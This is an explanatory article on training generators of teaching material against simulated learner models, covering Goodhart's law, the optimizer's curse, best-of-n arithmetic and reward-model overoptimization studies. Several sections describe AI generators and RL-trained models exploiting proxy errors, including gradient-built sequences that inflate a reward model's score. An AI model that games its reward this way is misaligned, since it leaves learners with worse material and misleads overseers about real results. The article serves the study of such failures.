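# Optimizing artifacts against a model of the human learner: how the model's errors get exploited and what limits the damage

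## The generator, the learner model and the person who has to learn

Optimizing against a learner model produces teaching material with two programs. The first, the generator, writes artifacts for people to learn from, such as worksheets, explanations, practice schedules, games, or an automated tutor's replies. The second, the learner model, predicts what a person would do or learn after using an artifact, and the generator is trained to make that prediction as favorable as possible. Researchers have tried versions of this since the 1960s, and language models have recently made both programs much easier to build. The learner model is a proxy, an inexpensive substitute for results from real students. The generator's reward depends on the proxy's prediction, and a person who uses the material may not learn what the model predicted.

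### The loop

One example is a generator that produces vocabulary practice sheets for English speakers learning German. Every sheet covers the same 40 words, and the generator sets how often each word appears, the order of the words, and the hints and example sentences that go with them.

Training runs in a loop. The generator proposes a sheet, x. The learner model takes x and returns a proxy score, S(x), which here is the number of the 40 words it predicts a learner will translate correctly one week later. An update rule then changes the generator to make it more likely to produce sheets like those that scored high and less likely to produce sheets like those that scored low. In reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, the update adjusts the generator's internal weights. A cruder program can instead write a thousand sheets and keep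 the one with the highest score. After enough rounds, training stops and a person gets the sheet.

What people learn from x, on a stated test at a stated delay, is the real uptake, U(x). For the practice sheets, U(x) is the average number of words that learners translate correctly after a week, with the sheet out of sight. The model error is the difference:

e(x) = S(x) − U(x)

If the model predicts 31 words and learners average 24, the model has overrated the sheet by seven words, so e(x) = 7. Since S(x) = U(x) + e(x), a generator can raise its score either by teaching more or by finding sheets that the model overrates, and the score alone doesn't show which it did.

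Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, ran such a loop for chess coaching. Each round started from a real player's wrong move. The tutor, a language model, wrote guidance. A frozen simulator (one whose weights stay fixed) read the guidance and picked a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish measured how much the new move improved on the old one. The tutor's reward was based mainly on that improvement. No human player read the guidance until training was over.

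### Why use a proxy at all

Testing each sheet on real learners instead would take almost four years for two hundred rounds of the loop, because each round needs a one-week test. Each round also needs new learners, because someone who has already studied the 40 words is no longer a beginner.

Existing records of real students are of limited help. Yang and colleagues report that assembling enough data on individual students typically takes months to years, and in the collection of second-language English essays they used, the median learner had written three. Simulated students avoid these limits, and they can also attempt the same problem repeatedly as if for the first time, which a person can't do. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained a math tutor called Eduardo with RL and scored every practice dialogue by having a simulated student attempt the follow-up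 problem 16 times.

Training a generator on real learners would also mean that people had to study from bad sheets, since a generator writes many of them early in training. When the learners are children, even the preparations are considerable. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) obtained full parental consent and the children's own assent for data from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, and recorded nothing that could identify them, although the study was only a reading test and involved no untried teaching.

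Platforms with enormous traffic can optimize on real students instead of a model of them. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes an online tutoring system that tuned its feedback this way. In biology, students got 68% of their second attempts right under the learned feedback policy and 59% under random feedback, over roughly 31,000 sessions each. This worked because the result of each choice arrived within the session. A designer who has a few hundred learners and cares about what they remember next week gets far fewer results and waits longer for them.

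### Kinds of learner model

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, was the canonical approach before language models, according to the review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025). It treats each skill (for the practice sheets, each word) as being in one of two hidden states, known or unknown. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* lists the model's four probabilities: that the student knows the skill at the start; that a student who does not know it learns it at a given practice opportunity, which stays constant over time; that a student who does not know it guesses right; and that a student who knows it slips and answers wrong. After each answer, the model revises its estimate by Bayes's rule, then adds the chance that the student learned the skill from the practice. Suppose the estimated probability that a student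 knows *Fluss* (river) is 0.40, with a guess probability of 0.20, a slip probability of 0.10 and a learning probability of 0.15. A correct answer raises the estimate to (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75, and the learning step raises it to about 0.79. After a wrong answer, the same two steps would give about 0.22.

*Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (Schill, 2026) defines a memory model as one that predicts the probability that a student still remembers a flashcard at some future time. A separate scheduler uses those predictions to decide which card to show when. One early form, from the developers of the flashcard program SuperMemo, is R(t) = e^(−t/s), where t is the number of days since the last review and s is the stability of the memory. If s is 10 days, the chance of recall after a week is about 50%, and a review that doubles s raises it to 70%. A current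 open-source model, FSRS-7, tracks three quantities per card and has 34 fitted weights, while Schill's own model gets within a few percent of its accuracy using seven. Such models are fitted to flashcard logs that cover only the intervals earlier schedulers chose, so a scheduler that tries very different intervals relies on extrapolation.

Both of these start from a theory of how people learn. A recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, can instead pick up the pattern from behavior. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had 101 people, about two-thirds of them with depression or bipolar disorder, choose repeatedly between two buttons that sometimes paid out a snack. The network took in the last button pressed and whether it had paid, and output the probability of each button coming next. After training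 it to match people's choices as closely as possible, the researchers froze its weights and let it play the game alone. Healthy participants were less likely to repeat a button that had just paid. Two standard reinforcement-learning models of choice predict the opposite whatever their settings, but the network reproduced the human pattern. It also predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than any of the rival models. Choosing between two buttons is very different from learning German nouns, though the same design could use practice words and answers as input.

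None of these three, in its usual form, can take the text of a hint as input. Knowledge tracing predicts performance on structured items well, as *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) notes, but it does not capture open-ended interaction. It also cannot distinguish two sheets that have the same words in the same order, even if one has far better example sentences. A language model can take the whole sheet as input. The easiest way to simulate a student with one is to prompt it to act like a student, but this tends to produce a very good student. Balog and Bakken's prompted models answered over 95% of the reading questions correctly, while real pupils answered 69% correctly. The other way is to fine-tune the model on records of real students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods against nearly 2,000 real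 math tutoring conversations and found that prompting performed poorly and fine-tuning much better, though still with limits. Macina and colleagues did neither. They used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the student without instructing it to play a role, reasoning that its mistakes would then be real.

Yang and colleagues score simulated students on two measures, and different kinds of simulator do badly on different ones. Fidelity is how often the simulator makes the move that the real player made. Responsiveness is how often it switches to the correct move after reading guidance. Maia2, a chess program that predicts human moves but cannot read advice, scored 0.45 on fidelity and 0.27 on responsiveness. The language model GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student, scored 0.23 and 0.72. Their fine-tuned simulators reached 0.51 and 0.91. I would not read too much into the 0.91,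 because the correct move counts as a success whether or not the real player would have found it, so a simulator that is too easy to teach would score well.

Which kind of learner model is good enough depends on its use. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a synthesis of research on tutoring with language models, reports that there is no single notion of a valid simulated student, and that validity for one use may not carry over to another. A model that schedules flashcards well may be useless for choosing between two explanations.

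A learner model can be built without any human data. In 2008 Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a program that designed simple grid games by evolving rules for how many red, green and blue things are on the board, how they move, what happens in a collision, and what score wins. As Togelius (2008) explains in *Automatic Game Design*, a random player tries each game first, and if it can win, the game gets a negative score. Otherwise a neural network learns to play, and the game's score is the network's best result after a set amount of practice. The theory was that a novice loses a good game but can learn to win it. The program produced a couple of working games, but none was very interesting by Togelius's own account, and whether people had more fun with high-scoring games was still an open question. When a reader suggested having people rate the games, Togelius agreed, and pointed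 out that this would take a lot of data and therefore games that people wanted to play.

### Atkinson's four ingredients

A designer needs more than a learner model to decide what to teach. *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*, by the Stanford psychologist Richard Atkinson (1972), lists four things to specify before anyone can derive an optimal way to teach. They correspond closely to the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each action has some probability of changing the state of the world and brings some reward.

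| Atkinson's ingredient | In a Markov decision process | For the practice sheets |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the learning process | States, and the probabilities of moving between them | Which words a learner knows, and how practice changes that |
| Admissible instructional actions | Actions | The sheets that the generator may write |
| Instructional objectives | What earns reward | Words recalled after one week |
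| A scale for costs and payoffs | The size of the reward | One point per word, less a charge for study time |

A teacher can't see what a learner knows and has to infer it from answers, so the process is usually only partially observable. Macina and colleagues describe their math tutor this way, with up to 22 turns of dialogue per problem. The sheet generator faces a simpler problem because it acts once and then the learner works alone.

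The third ingredient can change the answer a great deal. Atkinson considered how a school might divide a fixed amount of computer time among first-graders, using a fitted curve to predict each child's reading score from time at the terminal. Compared with equal shares, maximizing the class average raised the predicted average by 15% and the variance by about 15%, because fast learners pulled ahead. Maximizing the average under a cap on the variance raised the average by 8% and lowered the variance by 6%. These were the model's predictions, and no school had yet tried the second plan.

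Atkinson called the learning models of the day "totally inadequate" as accounts of human memory but still thought them useful for teaching. A model needs to capture only the part of learning that the task draws on. His evidence was an experiment with German vocabulary, which also shows why the choice of test matters.

### Three meanings of real uptake

Students in that experiment practiced 84 German words over 336 trials. The computer picked the words at random in one condition, and the students picked them in another. In a third, the computer used a small model of memory to pick the word most likely to become permanently learned if practiced next. During practice, the random condition had the highest share of correct answers and the model-driven condition the lowest. On a test of all the words a week later, the order was reversed, with 79% correct in the model-driven condition, 58% when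 students had chosen for themselves, and 38% in the random condition. This happened because random practice spends many trials on words the student already knows, which raises the share of correct answers during practice but teaches little.

"How much people learned" can mean at least three things. Immediate performance is how well someone does during practice or right after it. Delayed retention is what remains after a stated interval. Transfer is how well someone handles material they did not practice, such as a new sentence containing one of the 40 words. A sheet can do well on one and badly on another, so U(x) and e(x) are undefined until someone specifies the test. For the practice sheets, the test is delayed retention at one week.

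Training rewards often measure something narrower than the designer wants. The chess tutor's reward measured immediate performance, on a second try at the same position. Macina and colleagues tested for transfer as well. After the dialogue, the simulated student attempts a variant of the problem with new numbers or a new story, and everything the tutor wrote is hidden so that only the student's own words can help. The reward is based on the gain divided by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 40% to 70% correct counts as 0.5. But the test involves no delay, and a week's delay would not cause forgetting, because the simulated student's weights never change and whatever it has "learned" stays in the transcript. Macina and colleagues treat transfer of the tutor's skill to human learners as a separate question, which they approach through other benchmarks and another simulated student.

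### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can follow a goal closely until someone optimizes for it, because the ordinary ways of scoring well also serve the goal. Optimization finds other ways to score well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For example, a practice sheet with a high S(x) may well be good if a teacher wrote it. But if a generator writes a million sheets to get a high S(x), the top scorer could be one that repeats each word in a pattern the learner model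 overrates, and a learner could work through all of it and remember less than from the teacher's sheet.

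## Why searching for a high score finds the learner model's errors

The share of a high score that comes from model error rather than real uptake depends on how the errors vary from sheet to sheet, including on the unusual sheets that a long search finds.

### Picking the best of n sheets

The simplest search, called best-of-n, writes n sheets and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that U and e are independent across those sheets and that each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A U of 0 then represents the average sheet, and because the errors also average 0, the model neither overestimates nor underestimates the sheets overall.

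Variances of independent quantities add, so S = U + e has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 when n is 10, 2.51 when n is 100 and 3.24 when n is 1,000. Multiplying by √2 gives the winning sheet an expected score of 2.18, 3.55 and 4.58, respectively.

Real uptake U and error e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half of a sheet's score: E[U | S = s] = s/2. The winner's expected real uptake is therefore 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29, and its expected error is just as large.

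Suppose the average German practice sheet teaches 20 of the 40 words, and one unit equals two words. The best of 1,000 sheets then has a predicted score of 29.2 words, but learners recall 24.6. A designer who took the prediction literally would be disappointed by the 4.6-word shortfall. Learners still recall 4.6 more words than they would from an average sheet, and about one more than from the best of 100. The search would harm them only if they did worse than they would have with less search. Under these assumptions that never happens, however large n gets, although the prediction is always too high. The gains do slow down, and a million sheets would raise the expected score to only about 6.9 units above average and real uptake to 3.4.

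If the two spreads differ, the real share of the score changes:

E[U | S = s] = s × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e))

When errors vary twice as widely as real uptake, only a fifth of the gain is real. The share also shrinks as a generator improves, if its sheets all become about equally good while the model's errors stay as varied. An error that is the same on every sheet, such as overrating each one by seven words, does no damage to the search, even though it leaves the model badly calibrated. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks everything correctly, so best-of-n under it cannot lower true reward.

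### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have the same problem when they rank investments by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is entirely error.

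Real differences between the options reduce the curse, but less than the original paper suggested. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the case in which the true values are one standard deviation apart. They found an expected disappointment of 0.54 instead of 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

Their remedy is Bayesian. It moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. This can change which sheet ranks first if some estimates are more reliable than others. If all the errors have the same spread, it corrects the predictions but leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose that sheets average 20 words with a standard deviation of 2. A familiar kind of sheet scores 26, with a typical error of 1 word, and a strange one scores 28, with a typical error of 4. The adjusted predictions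 are 24.8 and 21.6, so the familiar sheet now ranks first. This adjustment requires knowing how large the errors are on strange sheets, and a learner model fitted to ordinary sheets gives little indication of that.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort Goodhart effects into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The curse is the regressional kind, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. They regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the designer still gets part of the expected gain, so a fall in real uptake needs another explanation.

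### When real uptake stalls or falls

Correlated errors explain less of the failure under search than one might expect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error and the goal depend on each other while keeping both normally distributed. Under heavy selection, the goal then changes in proportion to the score at the rate (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. This rate is negative only if c is below −a, meaning the model overrates bad sheets so strongly that higher scores go with lower uptake. In a normal distribution that would be true of the whole pool, so a check on a few dozen ordinary sheets would probably expose it. A model that looks good on ordinary sheets but fails under search must therefore have a different relationship between S and U among the top-scoring sheets.

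Even in the harmless case, the score is a poor guide to real uptake among the highest-scoring sheets. If U and e are independent and standard normal, the correlation between score and real uptake is 0.71 across all sheets but about 0.24 among those that score above 4.58. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because real uptake still rises with the score.

**Heavy-tailed errors** can cancel the benefit of searching for a high score. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When a sum that includes a heavy-tailed quantity is very large, that quantity usually accounts for almost all of it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error and true value are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, then the expected true value of items scoring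 above a threshold returns to the average for all items as the threshold rises. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound.

A score out of 40 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but a rare fault has much the same effect. Suppose one sheet in a thousand contains a pattern that makes the learner model predict a perfect 40, and these sheets are otherwise average. The table compares this with the earlier case.

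| Sheets searched | Predicted, no fault | Recalled, no fault | Predicted, with fault | Recalled, with fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.4 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 22.2 |
| 100 | 27.1 | 23.5 | 28.3 | 23.2 |
| 1,000 | 29.2 | 24.6 | 36.0 | 21.7 |
| 10,000 | 30.9 | 25.4 | 40.0 | 20.0 |

A search of 100 sheets rarely turns up one that the learner model overrates because of the fault, but a search of 10,000 almost always does, and learners then end up with a sheet no better than one picked at random.

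If the errors are largest where the goal is lowest, selecting for a high score gives a worse result than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so selection drives the goal toward its minimum. The goal falls faster in this case when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the outcome.

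**Errors that grow with distance from the fitted data** can make actual recall fall even without randomness. Suppose a learner who meets each word k times recalls 10 + 4k − 0.25k² words. Recall peaks at 26 words after eight repetitions, then drops as boredom sets in. The records cover only sheets with two to six repetitions, and a straight line fitted to them, 13.5 + 2k, stays within half a word of actual recall in that range. At 12 repetitions the line predicts 37.5 words, but learners recall 22.

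This is extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of a simple polynomial that fits well until selection moves to values where the missing terms matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

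Something similar has happened with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chat assistants against simulated users. One assistant earned higher rewards with a language model that role-played a user, but real people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. Suh and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since real users do not behave like the role-player. People preferred an assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages 58% of the time. Participants judged the conversations, and the study did not test what they had learned.

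**Features that raise S while lowering U** can mislead a search even if it stays close to the data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its reward to 0.64. Across the generator's normal outputs, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88. Yet a search that reliably finds the highest reward picks the third output, and acceptability drops from an average of 0.74 to 0.4.

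Such features often get into a model through causal Goodhart, in which someone acts on a correlation as if it were causal. In classroom records, the sheets with the most example sentences may come from the most careful teachers, whose pupils recall more for other reasons. A model fitted to those records predicts higher recall for sheets with more sentences. A generator then adds sentences, which raises the score without improving recall. If the extra reading also takes time away from practice, recall falls.

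In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward targeted surface features of the answers. Every feature moved in the rewarded direction. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed close to zero throughout. Stopping sooner would not have helped because there was no early period of real improvement.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. If a school bought whichever sheets scored highest, a publisher could tune its sheets to the school's learner model. Whether a generator trained by RL counts as adversarial is partly a matter of definition, since its reward is S and no other party is involved. But in practice it produces sheets that exploit the model's errors, as the publisher would.

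### Curves measured on reward models

The best measurements of this process come from reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train language models against them much as a generator trains against a learner model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as the search intensifies. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy by best-of-n or RL.

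They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is zero when the optimized model writes exactly as it did at the start and grows as its output becomes more different. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so it is about 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two formulas:

- For best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
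- For RL, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the change in gold score from the start, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The α term describes the initial gain and the β term describes the later decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise alone could not make the gold score fall. They chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

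The formula for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a search did best at n = 100, it would take around 5 million samples to fall back to the starting level. The formula for RL peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more optimization. More training data helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Increasing the size of the optimized language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not noticeably worsen the overoptimization.

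These experiments had no human learners, and no person judged answers while the curves were being measured. The gold standard was synthetic, and it scored the quality of a text, which is very different from what a reader remembers a week later. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can manipulate the proxy, though they thought their own models could not. A designer of practice sheets can't use the values of α and β, but can use the qualitative finding that a proxy useful for moderate search can be harmful for extensive search.

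*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) showed that true reward can rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Their theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point is too strong. If sheets improve with score except for a band of poor ones just below the very top, real uptake can rise, fall and rise again as n grows.

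Gao and colleagues had found no simple law for the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Allowing more divergence therefore stops helping once K exceeds log M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Extra data raises the ceiling slowly because of the logarithm. Under the formula, 500 times as many comparisons, the full range they tested, raise it by about 40%. This gold standard was also synthetic, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

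### Why accuracy on past artifacts is not enough

A designer would normally check a learner model on sheets that people have already used, but this check can easily miss the fault in the earlier table. The fault affects one sheet in a thousand and inflates that sheet's score by about 20 words, so it adds only 0.02 words to the model's average error, which is 1.6 words without it. A random sample of 200 sheets would contain no faulty sheet 82% of the time, yet a search of 10,000 sheets would almost always select a faulty one.

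The learner model's average accuracy only weakly limits the damage from best-of-n. Choosing the best of n sheets can make any given sheet at most n times as likely to reach a learner, so the expected size of the error on the winner can be up to n times the average size on ordinary sheets. A model that is off by half a word on average could in principle be off by 50 words on the best of 100, which is no limit at all for a 40-word sheet. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound on the loss from best-of-n that depends on the reward model's largest error anywhere, and knowing the average error helps very little in estimating that.

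Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared the accuracy of creative-writing judges with their usefulness for training. The judges were language models that picked the better of two stories. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold evaluator at every size tested. But when the judges were used to train story generators, the verdict-only judges led to higher peak quality, as rated by the same evaluator, in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and generators of 4 billion parameters, the generator trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by the end. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning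 may not have caused the difference.

Accuracy still matters. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up about equally well under optimization, whatever their size. But all their reward models shared one architecture and one source of labels, so the finding may not carry over to a designer's choice between a memory model and a language model, which can differ in both.

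### Random search and gradient search

Best-of-n can only find sheets that the generator already writes occasionally. If an error affects one sheet in a million, best-of-n needs about a million samples to find it. Gradient-based search instead calculates which small changes to a sheet would raise S fastest, makes them and repeats. The slope of S is the slope of U plus the slope of e, and the search follows this sum regardless of which part is steeper.

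Many small errors can add up. Suppose a sheet has 100 features, each with two settings, and the model overrates one setting of each feature by 0.1 words and underrates the other by the same amount. In a random sheet the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error with a standard deviation of 1 word. A search that adjusts each feature separately can choose the overrated setting for all 100, for a total error of 10 words. Random sampling would need about 10³⁰ sheets to find that combination. If these features affect real uptake only weakly, the search will choose the overrated settings even when they are slightly worse for the learner.

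Kwa and colleagues tried both kinds of search on a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. They then used a gradient-guided method to build sequences with high rewards. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the language model would write that sequence with a probability of around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it 1% of the time would add as much KL divergence as picking the best of 1.7 million samples, but would raise the average reward far less. This is mildly reassuring for a designer who samples sheets from a generator, or who penalizes it for straying from its original output, but a designer who edits sheets directly to raise the score has no such protection.

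RL falls between the two. Each update starts from the generator the last one produced, so the search can reach outputs far from what the original generator would write. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. RL started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

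## Errors in how learner models represent learning and forgetting

The errors a search finds depend on what the designers of the learner model left out or estimated badly. These errors are easiest to trace in explicit models, which are built from a theory of how people learn, because every assumption appears in their equations.

### Missing forgetting

The model behind the German vocabulary experiment in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Atkinson, 1972) puts each word in one of three states: permanent, temporary, or unlearned. The learner can translate permanent and temporary words but not unlearned ones. Practicing an unlearned word can make it temporary or permanent, and practicing a temporary word can make it permanent. A temporary word can become unlearned again when the learner gets a different word wrong, because learning one word interferes with another. Permanent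 words stay permanent, and the model assumes that the learner will remember only those words on the test a week later.

Suppose one practice moves an unlearned word into temporary memory with probability 0.6 and into permanent memory with probability 0.1, and moves a word from temporary to permanent memory with probability 0.2. For simplicity, words in temporary memory last until the end of the session and are forgotten by the delayed test. A sheet with room for ten practices can cover ten words once or five words twice.

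After one practice, the learner knows a word with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so practicing ten words once gives, on average, 7.0 known words at the end of the session and 1.0 a week later. A second practice raises the probability that a word is permanent to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.25 and lowers the probability that it is still unlearned to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Practicing five words twice therefore gives 5 × 0.91 = 4.55 known words at the end of the session and 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 a week later.

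A learner model without forgetting counts temporary words as learned, so it scores the ten-word sheet at 7.0 and the five-word sheet at 4.55. A generator trained on that score would write the ten-word sheet, and learners would remember a fifth fewer words than they would from the five-word sheet. The model error e(x) is the expected number of temporary words at the end of the session, which is 6.0 for the ten-word sheet and 3.3 for the five-word sheet.

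| Practices per word | Chance of knowing it right afterward | Chance that it is permanent | Permanent words gained per practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.128 |

Now suppose the full sheet of 40 words has room for 60 practices. The model, which ignores forgetting, predicts the highest score when every word gets one practice and 20 of them get a second. It predicts 32.2 words, but learners keep 7.0. If half the words were dropped and the other 20 were practiced three times each, learners would keep 7.8, but the model would predict only 19.5.

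With 120 practices, the same error does no harm, because three practices per word is the best plan with or without forgetting. The generator writes the right sheet even though the model overestimates its result by 23 words. Leaving out forgetting distorts the choice when practice time is scarce and the generator has to decide between covering more words and teaching fewer words well.

Standard Bayesian knowledge tracing has no probability of forgetting among its four parameters. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) trained an RL tutor on a simulated student that never forgot. At each step, the tutor could teach, quiz or review. It lost a point per step, gained one for a correct quiz answer, lost a fifth of a point for a wrong one, and received 500 points once the student had mastered everything. The trained tutor reached mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed rotation of the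 three actions. It used quizzes 36% to 39% of the time and reviews about 30%. The reward for correct quiz answers could explain this small shift from a third each just as well as the lack of forgetting. Hallmark did not train a tutor on a student that forgets, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a learner can do during practice, from learning, which is change that lasts. In Atkinson's terms, performance includes both temporary and permanent words, while learning includes only the permanent ones. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed the evidence and concluded that performance during instruction is often an unreliable guide to learning. Early research on animals and motor skills had shown that learning can happen with no visible change in performance. Later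 work showed that performance can improve without much learning.

Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, argued that typical training is far from optimal because its designers expect whatever speeds up improvement during practice to help later as well. Experiments on both motor and verbal learning contradict this assumption. In some of them, people performed better after training because of a change that had slowed their improvement during it.

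In Atkinson's experiment, the condition with the best practice scores did worst a week later, which fits this pattern. This result doesn't prove that difficult practice causes better learning, because the conditions also differed in which words came up.

A generator rewarded for correct answers during practice could raise its score further by returning to words the learner already knows, or by writing hints that give the translation away. Modeling forgetting accurately would not prevent this if the designer measures the score at the end of the session, before the learner has forgotten anything. Practice logs used as training data also record only whether an answer was right at the time. The learner can answer correctly both on words they will soon forget and on words they will remember, so a model fitted to a single session has little information for telling them apart.

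### Wrong parameters

Even a model with the right structure can have the wrong parameter values. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, studied which parameters matter most to a program that teaches by choosing examples. The program shows a learner labeled pictures of moths and butterflies, and the learner has to find the rule that separates them. The learner starts with many candidate rules, each with a plausibility score, and answers by picking a rule with probability proportional to its score. When a picture contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. The program uses its estimates of the initial scores and η to look for the smallest set of pictures that should bring the learner's error below a target, ε.

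Errors about the initial scores do limited damage. If every estimate is between (1 − δ₁) and (1 + δ₂) times the true score, Devidze and colleagues proved that the learner's final error is at most

ε × (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If the estimates are off by up to 50% in either direction, the learner's error is at most three times the target. There is no comparable guarantee when the learning rate is misjudged. For any target and any size of misjudgment, there are teaching problems in which the learner still gets at least half the pictures wrong at the end.

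The difference arises because an error in the learning rate compounds with each picture. If η is really 0.5 but the program uses 0.9, it calculates that three contradicting pictures will cut a wrong rule's score to a thousandth of its starting value, since 0.1³ = 0.001. After three pictures the real score has fallen only to an eighth, and the ratio between the real and calculated scores grows with every further picture. An initial score that is wrong by a factor of two stays wrong by that factor, and one extra picture makes up for it. Underestimating the learning rate wastes time instead. If η is really 0.9 and the program uses 0.5, it shows ten pictures where three would have been enough.

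Devidze and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 160 pictures and 67 candidate rules. Overestimating the learning rate left the simulated learner with a high error, and underestimating it made the set of pictures very large. Most of the damage came from stopping at the wrong point, so they suggest deciding when to stop by measuring the learner's actual progress, which a tutor can do but a printed sheet can't. No people took part, although this type of learner model comes from earlier work on teaching people to classify images.

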